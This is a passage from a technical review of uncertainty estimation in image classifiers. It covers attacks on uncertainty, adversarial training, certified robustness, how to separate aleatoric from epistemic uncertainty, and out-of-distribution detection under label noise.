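False confidence makes the system accept wrong answers that it would otherwise have sent to a person, and false doubt makes it refuse correct ones. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raised the uncertainty for every patient could overload the hospital with unnecessary tests without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. Accuracy figures would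 not reveal the attack, because the predicted labels stay the same.

### Adversarial training as a limit on uncertainty

The standard way to defend the label is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on altered images with their correct labels and keeps updating the alterations as the network changes. It is a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

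The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted alteration δ can cause for the image *x* with label *y*. The outer minimization finds the parameters θ of the network *f* that make the average of these largest losses as small as possible. An alteration is usually permitted if it changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount, such as 8/255 of the pixel's range.

The formula doesn't mention uncertainty, but entropy can't change unless the probabilities do. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, use a known inequality that makes this precise. If an alteration moves a share *d* of the probability between K classes, the entropy changes by at most

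d log₂(K − 1) + h(d),

where h(d) is the entropy of the pair (d, 1 − d). With ten classes and *d* = 0.1, the limit is 0.79 bits. A prediction whose entropy is further than that from the threshold can't switch between accepted and rejected.

However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee any particular value of *d*, and uncertainty can change even when the label doesn't. A ten-class prediction can fall from near certainty to 10.9% for the original class and 9.9% for each of the others. This leaves the label unchanged but raises the entropy almost to its maximum of 3.32 bits.

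Ledda and colleagues offer a more specific argument for two classes. Suppose an image's true probability of belonging to class A is *z*, and an attacker can lower the predicted probability of the correct class by β. They show that the loss is then lowest when the network gives class A a probability of

z − β(2z − 1).

With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. The network's entropy for the unaltered image is then 0.68 bits, while the entropy of an ideal network would be 0.47 bits without an attacker. Adversarial training therefore makes the network underconfident.

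They infer from this that the network is protected against attacks that raise its uncertainty and attacks that lower it. With two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so an attack that can't flip the label can't push entropy to its maximum. False confidence is also harder to produce because the entropy starts higher and has to fall further.

Both inferences are weaker than they seem. A two-class prediction of 51% to 49% keeps its label but has an entropy of 0.9997 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, so preventing label flips still allows almost all false doubt. The higher starting point helps only if the threshold stays fixed, and a developer who sets the threshold from the network's own scores on familiar images will raise it when those scores are higher.

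### Evidence from 23 robust networks

The better support is experimental. Ledda and colleagues tested 15 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, all from a public collection, on 8,000 images from each dataset. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that small alterations could produce, which they call the uncertainty span.

Assuming the published values use natural logarithms, the average span was 0.48 to 1.33 bits for 14 of the CIFAR-10 networks and 1.9 to 3.3 bits for the ImageNet networks. Ledda and colleagues consider the result for the remaining CIFAR-10 network unreliable, because its design interferes with the kind of test they used. The maximum entropy is 3.32 bits for CIFAR-10 and 9.97 for ImageNet, so an attacker could still move the estimate by roughly 15% to 40% of the maximum. The comparison included no undefended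 networks, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from adversarial training.

Accuracy under attack only roughly predicted the span. The network with the widest span on CIFAR-10 kept 64% accuracy under attack, while a network with one of the narrowest spans kept only 52%. Even before any attack, the second network's confidence averaged 39 percentage points below its accuracy. A network that reported the same high entropy for every image would have a span of zero but would be useless for deciding which answers to accept.

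This underconfidence gives some protection against overconfidence. When Ledda and colleagues perturbed the images to make the networks more confident, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks ended up overconfident on average, as did four of the eight ImageNet networks, including any that already were. But a network that is underconfident from the start sends too many correct answers to human reviewers even without an attack.

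Other studies are less reassuring. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty* (2024) reports perturbations that made confidence scores much less reliable without changing accuracy, even for classifiers trained to resist attacks on accuracy. In an MNIST experiment in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model also did poorly when the perturbations targeted entropy, although it was nominally robust to standard attacks. Adversarial training probably limits how far an attacker can move the entropy, but the changes that remain possible can be large enough to matter.

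Ledda and colleagues tested only networks that give a single set of probabilities, and they treat its entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Their theory also leaves out epistemic uncertainty, because it assumes unlimited data. They chose this scope because adversarially trained networks that estimate epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

### Certificates for Dirichlet-based models

Evidential models and their relatives estimate uncertainty through the counts of a Dirichlet distribution. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four such models on four datasets. The models were a posterior network, which derives its counts from the density of the training data; a prior network, trained with example outliers; a network trained to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions; and a standard evidential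 network.

The models failed at three tasks:

- **Recognising their own errors.** Uncertainty was a good sign of which answers were wrong on unaltered inputs, but a much worse one on altered inputs.
- **Detecting attacks on the label.** None of the models did this reliably. The posterior network did well only for large alterations to some tabular data, where an altered input ends up far from the training data. On CIFAR-10 its detection got worse as the alterations grew.
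- **Separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.** The measure here was the share of flagged inputs that are flagged correctly, averaged over thresholds. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the posterior network scored 82% on unaltered images. It fell to 22% when Kopetzki and colleagues altered the familiar images to look unfamiliar, and to 23% when they altered the house numbers to look familiar.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better attack may succeed. A certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a certain size can change the decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed a method that works for large networks. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. For a yes-or-no decision, if a share *p* of the copies agree, the answer can't change within a distance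 of σ Φ⁻¹(p). This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error, with 1 − *p* in place of the error rate. Because the method estimates *p* from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Kopetzki and colleagues applied this to deciding whether an input is familiar. They set a threshold on each model's uncertainty and smoothed the resulting yes-or-no answer. The table gives the percentage of images whose answer was both correct and certified, with σ = 0.1.

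| Model | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | House numbers, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, training with noise | House numbers, training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Posterior network | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| Ensemble-trained network | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

With ordinary training, three of the four models did well on one kind of image at the expense of the other. In an extreme case, with σ = 0.5, the prior network was certifiably correct on every CIFAR-10 image and on no house numbers. A detector that called every image familiar would get the same result, so the perfect score on CIFAR-10 does not show that the network can tell the two kinds apart.

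Adding noise to the training images made the posterior network and the ensemble-trained network more balanced. The evidential network improved on both kinds of image, but much more on house numbers. The prior network's bias reversed. Training on adversarial alterations usually only shifted the advantage from one kind of image to the other.

A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. With ordinary training and σ = 0.1, the posterior network gave certified wrong answers for 75% of the samples in one test. Kopetzki and colleagues call such cases worse than adversarial examples, because the error persists throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

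The certified distances in the table's experiments were also short, averaging between 0.06 and 0.28. The tests of robust networks allow every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which moves the image a distance of 1.74 if the values run from 0 to 1.

In their 2021 version, Kopetzki and colleagues again found that adversarial training had only a minor effect, but median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing uses the median of the scores for many noisy copies of an input, so a few extreme scores have little influence.

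This is consistent with the results of Ledda and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. An adversarially trained network may limit how far each score can move and still rank inputs badly. If familiar images typically have an entropy of 0.6 bits and unfamiliar ones 0.9, an alteration that moves a score by 0.4 bits can reverse their order.

Researchers have since extended certificates to other uses of uncertainty. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, consider classifiers that abstain when uncertain. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, the published version of the 2024 calibration study, gives upper bounds on how much perturbations can worsen a classifier's calibration.

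### Fewer errors or better-ranked errors

Selective prediction requires a classifier to be more uncertain when it is wrong than when it is right. Sournac and colleagues tested whether adversarial training achieves this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with seven methods, including their own, using two network designs, four ways of varying the training images and three random starts. Each comparison used the same training budget. They tested the networks on unaltered images, on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, and on images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to change the predicted label.

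Their main measure, the AUGRC, is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. The system accepts images in order of increasing uncertainty. The AUGRC averages, from accepting none to accepting all, the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, so lower is better. For a classifier that gets half the images wrong, a random order scores 25% and a perfect order 12.5%. The AUGRC therefore depends on how many errors there are as well as on how well uncertainty ranks them, whereas the AUROC for detecting errors measures only the ranking.

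Several defences raised accuracy under attack but were worse at distinguishing errors from correct predictions. Averaged over the four ways of varying the images, and counting unaltered and attacked images equally, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.1% with standard adversarial training to 69.9%, but AUGRC worsened from 7.85% to 8.00%. With basic image variation, its AUROC for errors was 81% on unaltered images and 93% on attacked ones, against 87% and 97% for standard adversarial training. A developer who chose a defence by accuracy alone could end up with a system that makes fewer errors but accepts more of them.

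Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training as a remedy. The network outputs one Dirichlet count per class, and training minimises

evidential loss + β × alignment loss,

where β is a constant that the developer chooses.

1. The evidential loss uses unaltered images. It penalises a low probability for the correct class and adds a smaller penalty for evidence in favour of the wrong ones.
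2. The alignment loss compares the logarithms of the counts for an unaltered image with those for an altered version, chosen to make the difference as large as possible within the permitted size. It penalises that difference.

Limiting changes in the logarithms limits changes in both the class probabilities and the total evidence. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, each count and each sum of counts can change by at most about 11%, and a class with a probability of 50% must stay between 41% and 61%. Training encourages this stability but does not guarantee it, so these bounds are not a certificate of robustness.

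These are the CIFAR-10 results for the larger network with basic image variation, in per cent:

| Measure | Images | Standard adversarial training | Evidential adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Unaltered | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Accuracy | AutoAttack | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Accuracy | Corrupted | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | Unaltered | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | AutoAttack | 12.32 | 10.70 |
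| AUGRC (lower is better) | Corrupted | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| AUROC for errors | Unaltered | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| AUROC for errors | AutoAttack | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| AUROC for errors | Corrupted | 85.1 | 84.1 |

The new method has better accuracy and AUGRC than standard adversarial training throughout, but slightly lower AUROC. Its advantage here comes from making fewer errors, not from ranking them better. It compares more favourably with the newer defences, matching or beating most of them on accuracy while losing less ranking quality.

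The gain depends on both the alignment loss and an older technique that perturbs the network's weights during training. Without the alignment loss, average accuracy over unaltered and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Without the weight perturbation, the AUGRC rose from 6.67% to 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% of standard adversarial training under the same conditions. The method also did worse than IKL-AT on CIFAR-100 with basic image variation, with lower accuracy under attack (27.8% versus 30.8%) and a higher AUGRC.

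The AutoAttack results probably make uncertainty look more reliable than it is. For both methods in the table, uncertainty detected errors better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, so the wrong answer need not be confident. In another setting, the AUGRC of standard adversarial training rose from 12.2% to 15.5% under a weaker attack, projected gradient descent with 100 steps. A weaker attack does not cause more errors, so the increase must come from worse ranking. Sournac and colleagues did not test perturbations that keep the label and change only the uncertainty.

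An evidential objective may also help larger models. Lu and colleagues trained CLIP with one that controls both the total evidence and the relative support for each class. This reduced the false confidence that attacks had caused across 16 datasets.

### What remains unprotected

Adversarial training prepares a network for alterations up to the size used in training, and a certificate's guarantee holds only within its radius. Ledda and colleagues tested no alterations larger than the standard sizes for their networks, so their results provide little evidence about larger ones.

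Epistemic estimates from ensembles are largely untested. The inequality for entropy extends to them but gives little protection. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, so if each can change by at most *b*, the mutual information can change by up to 2*b*. For two classes, moving even one percentage point of probability in each member gives a limit of 0.16 bits. The two passes in the earlier example, at 99% and 91%, had a mutual information of only 0.028 bits, so the limit is too loose to protect disagreement of that size. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Bayesian networks suggest that averaging over models won't provide that protection, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) likewise concludes that the uncertainty of such networks needs its own defences.

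Adversarial training also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, because it uses images from the known classes. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from new classes in CIFAR-100 and used entropy to tell them apart. Six adversarially trained networks had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84. When they altered the new images to look familiar, five of the AUROCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 and the sixth fell to 0.35, well below chance.

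They see the results as a sign of robustness, since similar attacks on undefended networks can make every unfamiliar image look more certain than any familiar one. That comparison sets a low standard for a detector. Even without an attack, five of the networks separated handwritten digits poorly, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78. The sixth separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.94 before the alteration and 0.91 after it, but it was also the network that fell below chance on the new classes.

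## Testing whether the two estimates respond to separate causes

Even without an attacker, the two estimates are useful only if one can rise without the other. If the epistemic estimate also rises for ambiguous digits, a post office that sends images with high epistemic estimates to an expert will send many that the expert can't read either. If the aleatoric estimate also rises for letters of the alphabet, the post office may accept errors as unavoidable when more training data would prevent them.

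### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first large test of whether the two estimates respond to separate causes. They implemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty on a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, then repeated the work on CIFAR-10 with newly trained networks. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy identity can split their total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

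The two estimates were almost interchangeable. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Corrupting the ImageNet images lowered the correlations only slightly, although it should have added epistemic uncertainty and made the estimates diverge.

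Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones. A network has seen fewer examples like them, so both its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be higher. To gauge the size of this effect, the researchers correlated each method's epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement among human annotators, and got at most 0.45. This figure is rough, since it is too high if the epistemic estimate itself responds to ambiguity and too low if annotator disagreement is a noisy measure of ambiguity. Still, it is far below the correlations of up to 0.99 found between the two estimates.

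Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each kind of uncertainty on a separate task. The epistemic task was to tell clean photographs from ones corrupted at the second of five strengths, which cut accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method trained to detect these corruptions at this strength. Ensembles did better at the third strength, and at the two highest the Mahalanobis distance did worse than a plain classifier. The aleatoric task was to match how much annotators disagreed about each image. No method stood out, and almost all reached a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46.

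The problem was clearest when each estimate was tested on the other's task. Expected entropy, the aleatoric measure, almost always detected corrupted images better than mutual information, the epistemic measure, and mutual information did notably well at predicting annotator disagreement. Blur hides information as well as making an image unusual, which gives the aleatoric estimate some reason to rise but doesn't explain why the epistemic estimate was worse at detecting corrupted images, its own task.

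The most promising result came from pairing the Mahalanobis distance, as the epistemic estimate, with the uncertainty of a plain classifier, as the aleatoric one. The Mahalanobis distance was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the classifier's uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that computing the two estimates at different points in the network helps, because the entropy formulas derive both from the same logits. But the Mahalanobis detector was built for one strength of corruption, and such a narrow score can easily be uncorrelated with anything else.

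Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, conclude from such results and from theoretical objections that no exact split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exists. But the benchmark alone shows only that the existing formulas fail to find one.

### What a correlation can prove

De Jong and colleagues replied that a correlation between the estimates does not prove anything by itself. If noise and ignorance occur together in a dataset, even two perfect estimates will correlate. A low correlation does not prove disentanglement either, because two independent sets of random numbers are also uncorrelated. *HybridFlow* (2025), which proposes a single model for both kinds of uncertainty, nevertheless treats a correlation near zero as a sign of disentanglement.

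The reply overstates its case by presenting the high correlations on ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model. Perfect estimates would correlate exactly as strongly as the true uncertainties, and independent errors would usually weaken that correlation. A correlation much higher than the true one therefore suggests that something besides the true uncertainties links the estimates. But the true correlation on ImageNet is unknown, and the only available figure, 0.45, is rough.

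De Jong and colleagues set four conditions for disentanglement:

1. The aleatoric estimate follows the true aleatoric uncertainty.
2. The epistemic estimate follows the true epistemic uncertainty.
3. The aleatoric estimate doesn't follow the true epistemic uncertainty, unless the two true uncertainties rise together.
4. The epistemic estimate doesn't follow the true aleatoric uncertainty, with the same exception.

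They call the first two conditions "consistency" and the last two "orthogonality". Mucsányi and colleagues had already stated nearly the same four conditions in an appendix.

A method can easily satisfy consistency without separating the two uncertainties. Suppose the true uncertainties vary independently with equal variance, and a method reports their sum as both estimates. Each estimate then has a fairly high correlation with its own cause, 0.71, but an equally high correlation with the other cause.

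### Changing one cause at a time

To test all four conditions, de Jong and colleagues ran two experiments, each meant to change only one kind of uncertainty:

- **Dataset size.** They trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data grow, and the aleatoric estimate should stay level.
- **Label noise.** They shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples in steps of ten percentage points. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly level.

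Because nobody can observe the true uncertainties, they used the classifier's error rate as a stand-in. An increase in errors counts as epistemic in the first experiment and as aleatoric in the second. They then combined four correlations into one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

¼ × ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, size) − 1| + |r(A, size)| + |r(E, noise)| ).

A and E are the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and r is the correlation of either estimate with the error rate in the named experiment. A perfect method scores 0. A method that tracks total uncertainty perfectly but reports it as both estimates scores 0.5, because the first two terms are 0 and the other two are 1.

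The table gives the average score over four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings. DropConnect resembles dropout but switches off individual weights instead of units. Flipout learns a mean and a spread for each weight, and is used here only in the fully connected layers.

| Source of the predictions | Entropy formulas | Predicted logit variance |
|---|---|---|
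| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

On average, every version that used the predicted logit variance scored worse than 0.5. The entropy formulas did slightly better. De Jong and colleagues name the deep ensemble with the entropy formulas as the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average in their table. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's score of 0.415 was the worst of the four entropy results, but its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with label noise, compared with only 0.59 for Flipout.

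With the entropy formulas, most of the error came from the orthogonality conditions. In the dataset-size experiment on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, and its correlation with the error rate was −0.90. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained an ensemble on subsets of CIFAR-10, its aleatoric estimate instead fell from 0.235 with 10% of the data to 0.084 with all of it. Wimmer and colleagues had also mostly seen the aleatoric estimate fall as the training set grew.

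The length of training probably explains the disagreement. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets, which gives a network time to memorise a small training set and become confident. When they kept the number of epochs fixed in a toy problem, the networks underfitted the small datasets and their aleatoric estimates were higher. In both cases the aleatoric estimate reflects the training schedule rather than noise in the outcome.

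The error measure also ignores the size of changes, because it uses a correlation. An aleatoric estimate that rises from 1.00 to 1.01 bits in step with the error rate therefore counts as a complete failure of orthogonality. The measure uses averages over a whole test set, but an operator has to act on a single input. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on the averages may not be enough for individual inputs.

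It also isn't obvious that label noise should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Suppose a learner starts with no idea how often annotators call a certain kind of image a 7, then sees 100 labels. If all 100 are 7s, its estimate of the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.01. If only 80 are, the standard deviation is 0.04, so the noise makes the learner less sure of the probability. The mutual information hardly changes, rising from 0.006 bits in the first case to 0.007 in the second. Even an ideal learner would therefore violate the fourth condition if it measured epistemic uncertainty by variance.

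### Half a success on ImageNet

De Jong and colleagues also trained three networks on ImageNet from scratch and compared three ways of splitting the uncertainty. Mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise, compared with 0.635 for the variance between members and 0.687 for the pairwise divergence. Part of the correlation for the variance may be legitimate, given the example above. All three measures followed dataset size closely, as an epistemic estimate should.

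The aleatoric estimate, expected entropy, failed the test because it followed dataset size as well as label noise. It tracked label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with dataset size was 0.947, which accounted for nearly all of the total error of 0.248. One sentence in the paper reverses this result by describing only the aleatoric estimate as orthogonal.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. To save computation, the researchers used only four dataset sizes and four noise levels, and ran each once. With four points, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A correlation near zero would also result if the epistemic estimate rose with moderate noise and then fell. The finding about the aleatoric estimate is more secure, because it agrees with the results from smaller networks.

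In another experiment, de Jong and colleagues removed one class at a time from the training data and tested whether each estimate could be used to detect it. They did not include this experiment in the error measure. They expected the aleatoric estimate to do no better than chance, but with deep ensembles and the entropy formulas it reached an average AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.741 for the epistemic estimate.

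### Pretrained networks

Separation was worse when de Jong and colleagues started from a pretrained network. They fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got a total error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. In their table, the epistemic estimate correlated with label noise at 0.985, and the aleatoric estimate correlated with dataset size at 0.904. The epistemic estimates were also very small, probably because all three members began with the same weights and stayed similar.

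The ensemble trained from scratch also consisted of ten much smaller networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage pretraining caused. Toure and Stephens found that label noise affected the epistemic estimate more when they froze pretrained features, which gives some independent support for pretraining as a cause.

De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also explain differences between Mucsányi and colleagues' results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Pretraining can't explain the high correlations in general, because they were at least as strong on CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch.

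### A test with known uncertainties

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods against the true uncertainty rather than a stand-in for it. They took 13 real tables of measurements and replaced the outcomes with numbers from a random process of their own. Because they knew the process, they could calculate how uncertain an ideal learner should be about each input. One of the researchers, Mucsányi, had led the earlier benchmark.

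The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the variance among the functions that remained plausible. A deep ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36. Most other methods also came within 0.15 of the true correlation, although one based on decision trees ranked the inputs almost identically on both estimates. This supports de Jong and colleagues' main point that estimates can correlate without being faulty.

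This result doesn't answer Wimmer and colleagues' objection that both parts of the entropy measures can't be high at once, because it comes from regression problems, which used variances, and variances have no shared maximum. A suitable correlation between the two estimates also didn't make them accurate. The methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.69 with an ideal target that also counts the model's own error, and the aleatoric estimates had correlations between 0.42 and 0.86 with the true noise.

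That error can end up in the wrong estimate. Suppose the true value at some input is 10, with a noise variance of 1, and a model too simple for the data predicts 13. Its average squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from the model and 1 from noise. An output head that learns the noise from these errors will estimate the noise variance as 10. Equally simple models in an ensemble may all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that such bias generally inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks the epistemic one.

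Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of an epistemic estimate. They trained models on white wines and tested how well they detected red ones. Most of the methods that estimated epistemic uncertainty well also detected red wines well, with AUROCs of up to 0.979. But red wines are so different chemically that distance from the training data was enough to detect them. When the researchers compared only wines at similar distances, the deep ensemble had the highest AUROC, 0.666, and the two methods with the best epistemic estimates scored only 0.547 and 0.534.

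### Detecting new inputs after training on noisy labels

The two causes can also interfere with each other, if errors in the training labels make unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise later. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 OOD detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, with three random starts each, and saved each network at its best validation accuracy and again at the end of training. The labels included real annotation errors, at rates from 9% to 40%, and artificial errors at the same rates.

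The median AUROC fell by more than 5 percentage points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The next table gives the AUROC of four detectors on CIFAR-10 with real annotation errors, each using the network that suited it best. The Gram detector checks whether features at several depths of the network vary together as they did in training.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
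|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.830 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 |
| Gram | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 |

Much of the explanation is arithmetic. A detector's AUROC is a weighted average of two others:

accuracy × AUROC(correct) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC(wrong).

The overall AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is an average of two AUROCs, weighted by the classifier's accuracy and error rate. The first compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the classifier gets right, and the second compares them with familiar ones that it gets wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the second was typically about 0.5 for the maximum softmax probability, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. If the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.5, the overall AUROC is 0.93 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.82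 for one with 70%. Noisy labels therefore lower the overall AUROC simply by making the classifier get more familiar images wrong, because the detector can't distinguish those images from unfamiliar ones.

At the same error rate, different kinds of noise led to similar accuracy, but uniform noise harmed outlier detection most. Gala describes uniform noise as generally the least harmful kind, so that ranking doesn't hold for outlier detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' explanation is that errors spread evenly over all images make the network less confident about everything, while concentrated errors let it stay confident elsewhere.

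Detectors that measure distances between features were the most robust, presumably because they depend less on the predicted class. Pretraining the network on ImageNet didn't remove the problem when the task was to recognise new bird species or aircraft models. None of the 20 detectors used mutual information, so the study doesn't test the epistemic measure directly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which uniform label noise also weakened OOD detection with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

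Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, argue that most training methods designed for noisy labels do little to improve detection, because they correct the predicted probabilities and leave the features distorted. Their method adds a second step, which assumes that clean features lie mostly along a few directions, about one per class, and penalises any part of an image's features that falls outside them. The detector then measures how far a new image's features lie from their nearest neighbours among the cleaned training features. Al Azad and Ibrahim report large improvements over existing detectors, especially with severe label noise.

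In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods for noisy labels. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, six of the methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROCs for near outliers ranged from 0.478 to 0.774. DivideMix, a widely used method, became worse at separating its own errors from unfamiliar images when trained on noisy labels instead of clean ones. Its AUROC for this task fell from about 0.71 to 0.50 even though it made fewer errors, so the number of errors alone can't explain the drop. Most of the confusion involved familiar images that the network misclassified with low confidence. Training on artificial outliers near the class boundaries partly reduced this confusion, mainly for far outliers.

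Their results with real annotation errors were mixed. On a collection of food photographs, the most accurate method was also the best detector. On the worst set of crowd-sourced CIFAR-10 labels, the same method had 85.7% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.429 for far outliers, while a slightly less accurate method reached 0.876. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little, but an AUROC gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

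## Whether "reducible" and "irreducible" divide uncertainty in two

Tests that vary the size of the training set depend on the assumption that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not change aleatoric uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, however, had defined both labels by what the modeller expects to be able to reduce, so the same uncertainty can change its label when someone chooses another model or measures another variable.

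Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coin toss in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, though most people treat the toss as pure chance. Suppose a camera records the start of each toss, and a program predicts the result from the recording with 90% accuracy. The prediction reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The 0.53 bits it removes are aleatoric for someone who has no camera and epistemic for someone who could install one.

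Both values are correct. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when *p(y | x)* is known, and the recording adds a variable to *x*.

Even aleatoric uncertainty has to be estimated. Li and colleagues, writing about the reliability of structures, give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past measurements, so their model of the randomness is also uncertain and improves with more data.

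### Training data that never answer the question

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common beliefs about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The proof uses an input X that is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

- Every training example has X = 0, and its label is a fair coin flip unrelated to J.
- At X = 1, the label always equals J.
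- The learner knows these rules but not the value of J, and has to predict the label at X = 1.

The learner gives each label a 50% probability, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. J determines the label, so the expected entropy given J is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. The training labels carry no information about J, so these values stay the same even after a million examples. One labelled example at X = 1 reveals J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

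The first belief is that epistemic uncertainty equals mutual information, which makes the whole bit epistemic. The second is that epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data, so the bit isn't epistemic. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the second belief makes the bit aleatoric, but the aleatoric measure is zero. So no two-way classification is consistent with both beliefs.

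Young credits earlier authors with noticing that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate matters. What the proof adds is a case in which the usual measure and the usual definition give opposite answers. Young's solution is to divide epistemic uncertainty by the data that would remove it:

| Part | What removes it | Its size at X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if J is known | 0 bits |
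| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | 0 bits |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | 1 bit |

A post office could face the same problem if it trained its digit classifier on American envelopes and then received European mail, in which some writers give a 1 a long upstroke that makes it look like an American 7. The classifier could learn which digit these writers mean from a few labelled European envelopes, but not from more American ones. Advice to "collect more data" is therefore useless here unless it specifies where to collect them. Similarly, ordinary data collection would never supply the altered images used in adversarial training.

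Young's example yields the full bit only because the learner's hypotheses include both values of J. An ensemble trained on American envelopes may have no such hypotheses about foreign handwriting, so its estimate can omit mechanism-reducible uncertainty even when that uncertainty is large.

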